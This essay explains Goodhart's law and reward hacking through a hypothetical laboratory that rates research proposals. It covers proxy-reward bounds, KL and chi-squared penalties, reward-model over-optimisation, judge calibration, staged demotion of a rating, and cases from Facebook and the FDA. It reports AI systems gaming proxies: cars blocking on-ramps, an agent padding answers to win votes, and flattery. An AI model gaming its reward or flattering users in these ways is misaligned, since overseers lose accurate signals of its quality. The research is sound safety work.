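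Goodhart's law also has a weak form, in which further selection is useless but harmless. This happens, for example, when true values are spread evenly over a fixed range and errors follow an exponential distribution. Once the rating threshold is high enough, raising it selects larger errors but leaves the average true value unchanged. In the most favourable case, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as benign, the true values have a heavier tail than the errors and selection remains useful.

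For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a share smaller than √(1/*r*² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about half of all items at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. At 0.30 it exceeds 100%, so any selection by the laboratory could be counterproductive. But the rule is too strict for the laboratory because scores on a fixed scale can't contain enormous errors. Vote counts and reward model scores often have no such limit.

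A reversal doesn't require extreme errors. The table compares three invented pools of proposals, each with a correlation of 0.30 between ratings and outcomes. In the "straight line" pool, ratings and outcomes both follow a normal distribution. In the "curve" pool, expected outcomes rise with ratings up to 1.5 standard deviations above average and then fall, perhaps because the most exciting proposals are too ambitious to finish. In the "harmful trait" pool, 2% of proposals include an experiment that is too expensive to run, and including it raises the rating by three standard deviations and lowers the outcome by one.

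| Share of proposals funded | Gain: straight line | Gain: curve | Gain: harmful trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| One in 20 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| One in 100 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.46 |

A laboratory that funds 60 of 600 proposals still gains despite the harmful trait, because only 12 proposals have it. If the laboratory funded just six, proposals with the trait would take about nine-tenths of the places. The laboratory could easily miss the problem beforehand, since a lottery sample of 120 would contain only two or three such proposals.

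### A worst-case bound

A laboratory choosing among finished proposals can test some of every kind, but an AI system in training can produce behaviour that nobody has tested. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) account for this in the definition of reward hacking they give in *Correlated Proxies*. They call the system's behaviour before optimisation the base policy. They count a reward as a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

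One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated in ordinary driving. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation in ordinary driving gave almost no information about what would happen if cars did.

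Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly this can turn out:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, *χ*², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average of (*r* − 1)² under the base policy, where *r* is an item's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy.

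The proof is short. Standardise both rewards under the base policy, then subtract *r* times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has an average of zero and a variance of 1 + *r*² − 2*r*², or 1 − *r*². The new policy changes the average remainder by the base-policy average of the remainder times (likelihood ratio − 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average can't exceed the root-mean-square of the remainder times the root-mean-square of (likelihood ratio − 1), which is √(1 − *r*²) × √*χ*². The change in the remainder also equals the proxy gain minus *r* times the true gain, so

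proxy gain − *r* × true gain ≤ √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)

and rearranging gives the bound. The factor 1/*r* might suggest that a weaker proxy gives a better guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the opposite holds, because the highest value the bound can reach for a given divergence rises with *r*.

For the laboratory, the base policy is to pick a proposal by lottery, and the new policy is to pick one from the top-rated tenth. Each proposal in that tenth becomes ten times as likely, and the others become impossible. The divergence is therefore 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1², or 9. The proxy gain is 1.755, so at a correlation of 0.30 the bound is

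(1.755 − √(0.91 × 9)) / 0.30 = −3.69

This guarantees nothing, because no tenth of a pool can average more than three standard deviations below the pool's mean. The bound rises above zero only if the correlation exceeds 0.81.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − proxy gain²)

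For the laboratory this is 0.53 − 2.32, or −1.79. The 0.53 is the same linear forecast the laboratory used to set its gate, and the 2.32 is the furthest the outcome could fall below that forecast if the relationship is not a straight line.

The forecast of +0.53 is the laboratory's best estimate if the relation is roughly straight, which the laboratory can check on its plot. The bound of −1.79 covers every possible shape, including one in which the top-rated tenth does terribly but the other proposals still produce an overall correlation of 0.30. The laboratory has direct evidence against anything so bad, because about 12 of its 120 results come from that tenth. It should use the forecast to choose among proposals like those it has tested.

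A developer who trains a model to earn high ratings may have no outcome data for the behaviour that training produces. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, the divergence between them is infinite and neither bound gives any protection. However high the correlation between ratings and outcomes was before training, it provides no evidence about that new behaviour.

The tighter bound's penalty disappears if each proposal's chance of funding rises linearly with its rating, so the laboratory could use ratings without assuming that outcomes also rise linearly with them. If no rating is more than three standard deviations below average, it could hold a weighted lottery in which the chance of funding is one in ten at the average rating, one in five at three standard deviations above average, and zero at three below. At a true correlation of 0.30, the expected gain would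 be 0.10 standard deviations whatever the shape of the relation between ratings and outcomes. That only just covers the cost of rating, so the laboratory would give up almost the entire gain to avoid assuming a linear relation.

### Keeping close to the base policy

The bound suggests rewarding a system for its proxy score and penalising it for moving away from the base policy. Developers of language models already do something similar, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the penalty. This is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. For the laboratory's top tenth, the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. A response that becomes a thousand times more likely adds much more to the chi-squared divergence than to the KL divergence, so a chi-squared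 penalty discourages rare, extreme responses more strongly.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five tasks. Besides traffic, these were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a simulated patient, training a language model, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. In the language-model task, a larger reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

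| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, best chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
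| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward, but optimising it without a penalty did worse than the base policy. The best chi-squared penalty improved on the base policy in every task. Outside the language-model task, the penalty applied to the situations a policy reaches as well as its individual actions. This mattered most for insulin, where the proxy favoured cheap treatment. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the base policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar can move far outside the healthy range.

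Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the penalty strength that produced the most true reward, so these results show what a well-set penalty can achieve. A developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. Keeping a policy close to familiar behaviour rules out many improvements as well as many harms.

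Liu and colleagues trained each policy against the worst true reward compatible with an assumed correlation. Their policies did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in that worst case. On the actual true reward, the basic version of their method scored higher in the pandemic and insulin tasks but lower in the other three.

Their method also depends heavily on the correlation that the developer assumes. In the tomato task, the base policy earned a true reward of 5.96. The new method earned 8.24 when the assumed correlation was 0.4, but only 0.13 when it was 0.1 and 0.37 when it was 0.9. A developer who assumed either of those last two values would have done much worse than by keeping the base policy. If some true outcomes are available, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from them and, for extra caution, using the lower limit of Fisher's interval. The laboratory follows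 the same principle when it gives its rating a weight of 0.13.

### Reward-model over-optimisation

The standard evidence for limiting optimisation in language models comes from Gao and colleagues in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised language-model responses for the proxy scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence. Beyond a certain divergence, it stalled or fell while the policy was still optimising the proxy score, which researchers call over-optimisation.

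Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports it across a wide range of simulated environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. Aouad and colleagues cite similar results for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Larger models seem to help in some respects. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores in the original experiments, and that under direct training a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

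The effect of a more capable optimiser is less certain. Gao and colleagues found little difference between policies of different sizes, but they tried only two. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites experiments in which more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more, earning a higher proxy reward but a lower true one. So a developer can't assume that a limit that worked for one model will work for its successor.

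Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

Their explanation starts from random draws. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution lies at most about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above average. A set of *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses, so anyone relying on those comparisons can expect to do no better than the best of 2*M* draws. Once the divergence exceeds roughly ln *M*, the comparisons provide no further information, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

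Extra data helps little because the logarithm grows so slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm from 6.9 to 13.8, which doubles the divergence that the data can support but raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

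The preference labels in those experiments came from the gold model, in some cases with random noise added. The experiments therefore covered raters who make random mistakes but not raters who share a bias. If users consistently prefer flattery, as they seem to have done with the GPT-4o update, collecting more of their ratings will train a reward model to match that preference more closely.

Random error may not explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found that the errors of the reward models it examined were not heavy-tailed. It also proves that if such errors are independent of true value, harder optimisation shouldn't lower the true value. It therefore suggests that the errors do depend on true value, because people may dislike the features that inflate a response's score. The harmful trait in the table above works this way.

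By contrast, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that a link between value and error does not change the nature of the effect when neither has a heavy tail. The two findings may be compatible, since theorems of this kind usually describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter. In the harmful-trait pool, the loss is large when the laboratory funds one proposal in 100. The average outcome of funded proposals would rise back above the pool's average if the laboratory funded fewer than about one in 3,000, but a laboratory with 600 proposals cannot be that selective.

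### Repairing the reward

A developer can also correct the proxy as optimisation exposes its faults. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to make each round more informative. They train a policy on the proxy, pair examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy, and ask which of each pair is better. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the cycle repeats. The training favours small corrections and mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy had overrated. In the traffic example, it would penalise blocking the on-ramp and leave the rest of the reward for speed mostly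 unchanged.

They tested this on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks. After repair, the policies earned more true reward than the reference policy in all four. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and applying a penalty like that of Laidlaw and colleagues. When they trained new policies on the repaired reward for longer, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task, where repair had only delayed the point at which optimisation becomes harmful.

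The comparisons in these tests came from a program that knew the true reward and added some noise. A human judge who watched the same traffic simulation might notice a blocked ramp, but a person asked to compare two chatbot answers may prefer the flattering one again. Human feedback can repair the reward only if the new judgements are more accurate than the old ones. The laboratory has a safer source of corrections in the measured results of the proposals it funds and runs. If several top-rated proposals fail for the same reason, it can change its scoring instructions and test the new ratings on a new lottery.

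### When researchers write for the raters

Penalties and repairs apply to a system that the developer controls, but the laboratory has no such control over its researchers, who can read the list of winners and copy whatever the winning proposals have in common. One of the AI agents in RSI Arena did much the same when it worked out from the votes that longer answers won. If enough researchers change how they write, the correlation of 0.30 describes only the earlier pool of proposals. The bounds don't help either, because they assume that the laboratory is still choosing from that pool.

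El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar point about recommendation systems. In a simple simulation, they let an algorithm's recommendations change the user's preferences, and found that this feedback alone could make further optimisation harmful. They conclude that testing an algorithm on a fixed set of data is not enough, because the test can't include changes the algorithm will cause. The same limit applies to the laboratory's 120 results, which are also a fixed set of data.

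How much researchers gain by gaming the rating depends on how the laboratory uses it. With a cut-off, a slightly higher rating can guarantee a run for a proposal that would otherwise fall just below the line. In the weighted lottery described above, raising a rating by one standard deviation would increase the chance of a run by only 3.3 percentage points. Researchers would have much less reason to spend a week polishing a proposal, but the laboratory would give up most of the 0.53 standard deviations it hoped to gain by choosing the top tenth.

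## Watching for divergence and demoting the rating

The laboratory has to keep running some proposals that it did not select by rating. Otherwise it can't find out how well the rating works once researchers have begun writing proposals to please the raters. It should also decide in advance what to do if the results are bad, because by the time they arrive some of its staff will have reasons to keep the rating.

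### A permanent share for the lottery

The laboratory holds a round every quarter. Under its gate, 50 of the 60 runs are allocated by rating and the other ten by a lottery over all 600 proposals. The proposals drawn by lottery are the audit sample, and staff rate them like all the others.

Ten results a quarter would reveal very little. The table gives the 95% margin of error when the observed correlation is near zero.

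| Audit runs per quarter | Margin after one quarter | Margin after four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.63 | ±0.31 |
| 30 | ±0.36 | ±0.18 |
| 60 | ±0.25 | ±0.13 |

The laboratory chooses 30 and pays for the 20 runs beyond its usual 60, which raises its computing bill by a third. But each extra run is as likely to produce an improvement as any other proposal chosen at random.

With 30 results the margin of error is still nearly 0.4, so one quarter's results can reveal only a very large drop in the correlation. The laboratory could conclude that the correlation had fallen below its break-even value of 0.057 only if it observed a correlation of about −0.31 or lower. It also can't require the rating to pass the original gate again every quarter, because with 30 results a rating with a true correlation of 0.30 would fail about three times in four.

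Suppose the laboratory pools the 120 audit results from four quarters and finds a correlation of 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.23. The best estimate is just below break-even, which suggests that rating proposals is not quite worthwhile. But the interval includes values at which it would be well worth doing, so the laboratory hasn't shown that the rating has failed. The fall from 0.30 may also exaggerate the change. Ratings are more likely to pass a gate when the sample happens to favour them, so the laboratory should have expected some decline even if its researchers had changed nothing.

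Adding results from earlier years would narrow the interval but could hide a recent decline. If a rating had a correlation of 0.30 for three years and none in the fourth, the correlation across all four years would still be above 0.2. The laboratory therefore uses only results from the last four quarters.

It can learn more from each quarter by also looking at the 50 proposals that the rating chose. If the true correlation is 0.30, these should average about 0.54 standard deviations above the lottery proposals, and they would show no lead in just under 1% of quarters by chance. With a useless rating, they would show no lead in half of quarters. It is therefore a strong warning if the chosen proposals do no better than the lottery ones in a quarter, provided that both groups received the same computing and help from engineers.

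### Signs that arrive before the outcomes

A full-scale run and its scoring take the laboratory about three months. If the rating stops predicting outcomes, the laboratory will have used it to allocate 50 runs before the first bad results arrive. If results took a year, it would have allocated 200.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period and tests what an organisation can detect during it. He took about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, altered some of the data, and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before anyone learned which transactions were fraudulent. Indicators that need no outcomes, such as shifts in the transactions' features, detected every case where the transactions themselves had changed. They missed the cases where only the relation between those features and fraud had changed. No method can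 detect that kind of change without outcomes, because the available data look the same as before.

The laboratory can still watch for several signs during the wait. The simplest is ratings rising while outcomes stay flat. With 600 ratings a quarter, the laboratory can detect a rise in the average rating of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Changes in outcomes are much harder to detect. If ratings rose by half a standard deviation because the proposals were better, the old correlation would predict a rise in outcomes of only 0.15 standard deviations, which 30 audit runs couldn't distinguish from no rise. Higher ratings are therefore a reason to read the new proposals closely, and they become more worrying if several quarters pass without better results.

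Raters may also start to disagree more. If the reliability of their average score fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the extra noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.30 with later outcomes to about 0.26. But more agreement isn't always a good sign, because the raters may all have come to like the same fashionable method.

The style of the proposals may drift too. The laboratory can track their length, their stock phrases and how strongly each correlates with a high rating. If proposals grow longer every quarter and the longest ones get the best scores, researchers have probably noticed that the staff reward length.

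These signs can have innocent causes. For example, proposals may be longer because a new template includes a budget. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitoring system should ignore changes that don't reduce performance, since otherwise people have to investigate alarms for no benefit. So when an early sign appears, the laboratory moves ten of the next round's runs from the rating to the lottery to get better evidence sooner, instead of demoting the rating immediately.

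### Why repeated tests need a stricter standard

A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the laboratory calculates it once. If the laboratory recalculates it every quarter as results accumulate, and acts the first time the interval excludes the expected value, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 13% over four quarters and about 25% over five years. If the laboratory kept testing forever, it would eventually raise a false alarm.

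One remedy is a confidence sequence, which *Universal Inference* (2019) defines as an infinite series of intervals that are all valid at the same time. The laboratory could check the sequence after every run and stop whenever it liked, even if it stopped because the latest result looked bad. However, the intervals are wider. A common version, set to be narrowest at about 120 results, would give an interval from −0.23 to 0.32 around the observed correlation of 0.05, instead of −0.13 to 0.23.

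Statisticians have made these methods fairly easy to apply. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows how to calculate confidence sequences from the output of an ordinary regression, so the laboratory could monitor the slope of the line between ratings and outcomes. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) describes a test that can look for a straight-line correlation and that stays valid if the data change over time. However, this test checks only whether ratings and outcomes are related, and a rating can be related to outcomes without being worth its cost.

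No method catches small declines quickly. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay before an alarm grows as the decline gets smaller. A slow decline from 0.30 to 0.20 could therefore go unnoticed for years, although the rating would still be useful at 0.20.

If the laboratory fixes its test dates in advance, it needs less protection than a confidence sequence gives. A standard scheme for four tests requires a deviation of about 4.05 standard errors after the first quarter but only 2.02 after the fourth. A single test would require 1.96, so the last test is almost as sensitive as if it were the only one. The laboratory tests the correlation only once a year. In the other quarters, it checks only whether the chosen proposals did better than those picked by lottery. That check would raise a false alarm in about one year in 28 if the true correlation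 were still 0.30.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Companies that develop AI face a similar problem whenever they release a new version. They often have a language model, called a judge, score the system's answers, because asking experts or waiting for results costs much more. Even if the judge's scores closely matched the experts' on the old system, the new system's style may skew them.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking this for each new system. They first give every answer from one system a cheap score and obtain trusted labels for a small share of the answers. They then use isotonic regression, which finds the closest-fitting curve that never falls, to predict labels from scores. Suppose equal numbers of answers scored 60, 70 and 80, and their trusted labels averaged 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60. The last two averages are in the wrong order, so the method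 replaces both with their mean, 0.65. The curve can also account for answer length, since judges often favour long answers.

For a new system, the company applies this curve to the cheap scores and averages the predictions. It also obtains trusted labels for some of the new answers, with 50 to 200 suggested as a modest sample. Each labelled answer has a residual, which is its trusted label minus its predicted label. The method rests on an exact relation:

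true average − predicted average = average residual

If the average residual is close to zero, the company can reuse the curve for the new system. If the average residual differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the company either fits a new curve to that system's own labels or refuses to report a value for it.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. Five systems answered every prompt. The starting system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a system instructed to confuse and mislead the user. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the trusted labels came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

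Calibration mattered most for the size of the estimates. Averaged over all the settings tested, the uncalibrated scores ordered pairs of systems correctly 91% of the time, and the best calibrated version raised this to 94%. But the 95% intervals from uncalibrated scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while the recommended calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly and cost about a fourteenth as much as labelling everything.

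Three of the four new systems passed the audit. The unhelpful one failed because the curve had overestimated its quality by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system still ranked last despite this error, so Landesberg and Narayan kept the ranking but refused to report the system's value. In a separate test on computer code, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065 on average.

The trusted labels are the main weakness of this evidence. GPT-5 followed the same scoring instructions as the cheap judge, so the experiment shows that the method can predict one model's scores from another's, but not that either model's scores track what happens to users. A company could use later outcomes as its trusted labels instead without changing the mathematics. The failed audit was also an easy case, because the system had been instructed to perform badly. A system that flattered users might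 get high scores from both judges and pass the audit.

A zero average residual also doesn't prove that individual predictions are accurate. If the curve overestimates half the answers by 0.2 and underestimates the other half by 0.2, the average residual is zero even though every prediction is wrong. Landesberg and Narayan recommend closer checks where this matters, such as calculating the average residual separately for each tenth of the predicted scores.

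The hypothetical laboratory would be misled if it tested the average residual only on its lottery sample. Forecasts and outcomes for those proposals both average close to the pool's average, so the average residual would be near zero whether the correlation is 0.30 or zero. The test is informative for the 50 proposals selected by rating, because their forecasts are well above average. If the rating had become useless, their average residual would be about −0.54 standard deviations.

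### The steps of demotion

The laboratory's original gate allowed the rating to decide 50 runs, 20 runs or none. Before the first audit results arrive, the laboratory adds two smaller roles for the rating and writes down the thresholds for moving it between roles. Once a year, it applies those thresholds to the last 120 lottery results.

| Role | What the rating may do | Result that leads to this role | What 120 new lottery results must show before it moves up |
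|---|---|---|---|
| Sole allocator | Decide all 50 runs outside the audit sample | Lower confidence limit above 0.057 | Already at the top |
| Capped weight | Decide 20 runs | Observed correlation above 0.057, but the interval includes 0.057 | Lower limit above 0.057 |
| Tie-breaker | Choose between proposals that small-scale tests rank equally | Observed correlation from 0.025 to 0.057 | Observed correlation above 0.057 |
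| Warning flag | Prompt a second look at the lowest-rated proposals | Observed correlation below 0.025, but the lowest-rated tenth did worse than the rest | Observed correlation of at least 0.025 |
| Recorded only | Nothing | Upper limit below 0.057, or the lowest-rated tenth did no worse than the rest when the correlation was below 0.025 | Upper limit above 0.057 and worse results in the lowest-rated tenth |

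The rating can fall several steps at a yearly test. It also drops one step immediately if, in any quarter, the proposals chosen by rating do no better than those chosen by lottery.

With a correlation of 0.05, the rating becomes a tie-breaker. This is below the break-even value of 0.057, but that value assumes that staff rate ten proposals for each one they fund. To break ties, staff rate only the tied proposals and the audit sample. If the laboratory funds one of every two tied proposals, the break-even correlation is about 0.025.

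120 results are too few to distinguish reliably between the thresholds. Even a rating with a true correlation of 0.30 would lose its top role in about one year in five. Exact thresholds are useful mainly because nobody can reinterpret them after seeing the results.

Wrongly demoting the rating from sole allocator to capped weight does limited damage, because the 30 runs it loses go to the lottery. The laboratory then has 60 lottery results a quarter and can repeat the test after six months. If the rating is demoted further, the laboratory gives most runs to the proposals with the best small-scale tests, and collecting 120 new lottery results takes a year. Even a rating that is only recorded can be used to allocate runs again, as long as staff keep rating the 30 audit proposals before the runs start and nobody who allocates runs sees the scores.

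If a company has already trained an AI system on the ratings, lowering their weight does not undo what the system learned from them. The company may also have to retrain the system or, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, restore an earlier version.

### Keeping negative ratings

Low ratings can remain useful after high ones have stopped predicting outcomes, since staff may still notice that a proposal has no workable experiment. The same can be true of a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer.

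Low ratings can predict poor outcomes even when the overall correlation is weak. If the lowest-rated tenth of proposals did worse and all the others did equally well, a correlation of 0.05 would mean that the lowest tenth averaged about 0.28 standard deviations below the rest. However, a year's audit sample includes only about 12 proposals from that tenth, so the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 standard deviations. The laboratory can't justify rejecting proposals for low ratings alone, but it can justify having an engineer spend an hour checking whether a low-rated proposal is feasible before a run starts. Proposals in the audit sample skip this check so that the laboratory can keep learning whether low ratings predict poor outcomes.

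### Who may override the rule

Some problems need action before the yearly test. If researchers find a phrase that raises every score, the head of computing should be able to suspend the rating for a round without statistical proof. A mistaken suspension loses the benefit of using the rating for one round, but it also produces more lottery results.

Giving the rating a larger role than the rule allows is riskier, since it reduces the number of lottery results and benefits the people whose proposals score well. The laboratory lets only someone who neither rates nor submits proposals make that decision. That person must give a written reason, and the exception ends after one round. The laboratory also records the outcome of every exception, because that person's judgement is another approval signal that might be no better than the rating.

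### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook reduced the weight of a rating in stages, but the available account mentions no trigger set in advance for doing so. In 2016 it added five emoji reactions to its "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. In the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal documents to trace how much weight Facebook gave these reactions when ranking posts in users' feeds.

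| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook gave all five reactions the same extra weight at first, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Washington Post for focusing on anger. Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes more effort than a like and so shows a stronger response. But some of those responses were negative, and Facebook counted them as positive. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although this led Facebook to show similar posts more often.

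A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. By July, employees were circulating a proposal to count several of the reactions the same as a like or not at all. Someone blocked a worldwide change at the last minute, and a later proposal to reduce the weight of anger also failed. Facebook cut the weight to 1.5 in 2020, after further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

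Facebook therefore took more than a year to act on evidence it already had. Some of the debate was about whether to treat emotions differently at all, and one employee argued that anger could be essential to protest movements. A written trigger would have forced executives to answer that question before they knew which posts would lose, though it wouldn't have settled it for them.

According to Merrill and Oremus, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence after the angry reaction's weight fell to zero, and one document reported no change in user activity. Facebook had kept the weight high for years to protect activity that apparently didn't depend on it. However, the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the angry reaction, because Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" to two likes each and stopped counting single-character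 comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

The company kept using angry reactions, but as a warning sign instead of a positive signal. A spokesperson said it was still trying to reduce the distribution of content that received a disproportionate number of them.

Facebook's other demotions sometimes failed because its ranking scores had no upper limit. Its systems could halve the score of a post they classified as harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. A demotion that multiplies a score works only if the score has a cap, which is one reason the laboratory caps extreme ratings at two standard deviations.

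### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of provisional admission. Since 1992, its accelerated approval programme has let companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. An estimated 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received one of the drugs through this early access. About 80% of them took it for a use that the FDA later moved to regular approval, 17% for a use that later lost its approval, and 3% for a use that still had only accelerated approval. But only 45%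 took it for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, partly because confirmatory trials often measure another surrogate. The laboratory would make the same mistake if it checked its staff ratings against a second set of staff ratings.

Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave people on Medicare about 76,000 additional years of life by 2022. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. A stricter rule would have saved much of this money but might have delayed the three drugs that produced most of the benefit.

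The audits often arrive late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting verification had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials. Among 23 withdrawn approvals that had relied on trials without a comparison group, withdrawal took five years on average and ten in the slowest case. A late trial can itself be a bad sign. Among 102 cancer approvals that eventually became permanent, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugs with a high clinical benefit tended to finish their confirmatory trials sooner. The laboratory can avoid this delay because it draws its audit sample in the same round as it uses the rating, without relying on anyone to start a separate study.

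Removing an approval can be slow even after a trial has failed. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. According to the FDA, the confirmatory study did not verify a benefit, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer requested a hearing, which took place two years later. The drug lost its approval in April 2023, more than four years after the trial had failed, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena Enforcement Discretion, Compounding Still In Limbo Post Long-Awaited Withdrawal*. Fortune (2023) reports that this was the first time the FDA had formally forced such a drug off the market. In all earlier cases, the manufacturers had withdrawn voluntarily after the agency made its intentions clear.

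The laboratory's gate covers one use of the rating at a time, so the rating could lose its role in allocating runs and keep another role that had passed its own test. Drug approvals can be withdrawn in the same way. On 30 September 2026, the FDA withdrew its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a confirmatory trial had failed to show longer survival. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that a separate approval for the drug as part of maintenance treatment remains in place.

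The main difference is what happens if nobody acts. A drug keeps its accelerated approval until the company gives it up or the FDA completes a withdrawal, so delay favours the manufacturer. The laboratory's permission to use the rating lapses after each round unless a new test renews it. Automatic lapse suits the laboratory because it can always fall back on a lottery. For the 18 cancer drugs with overdue trials, the same rule would have taken effective treatments from patients along with useless ones.
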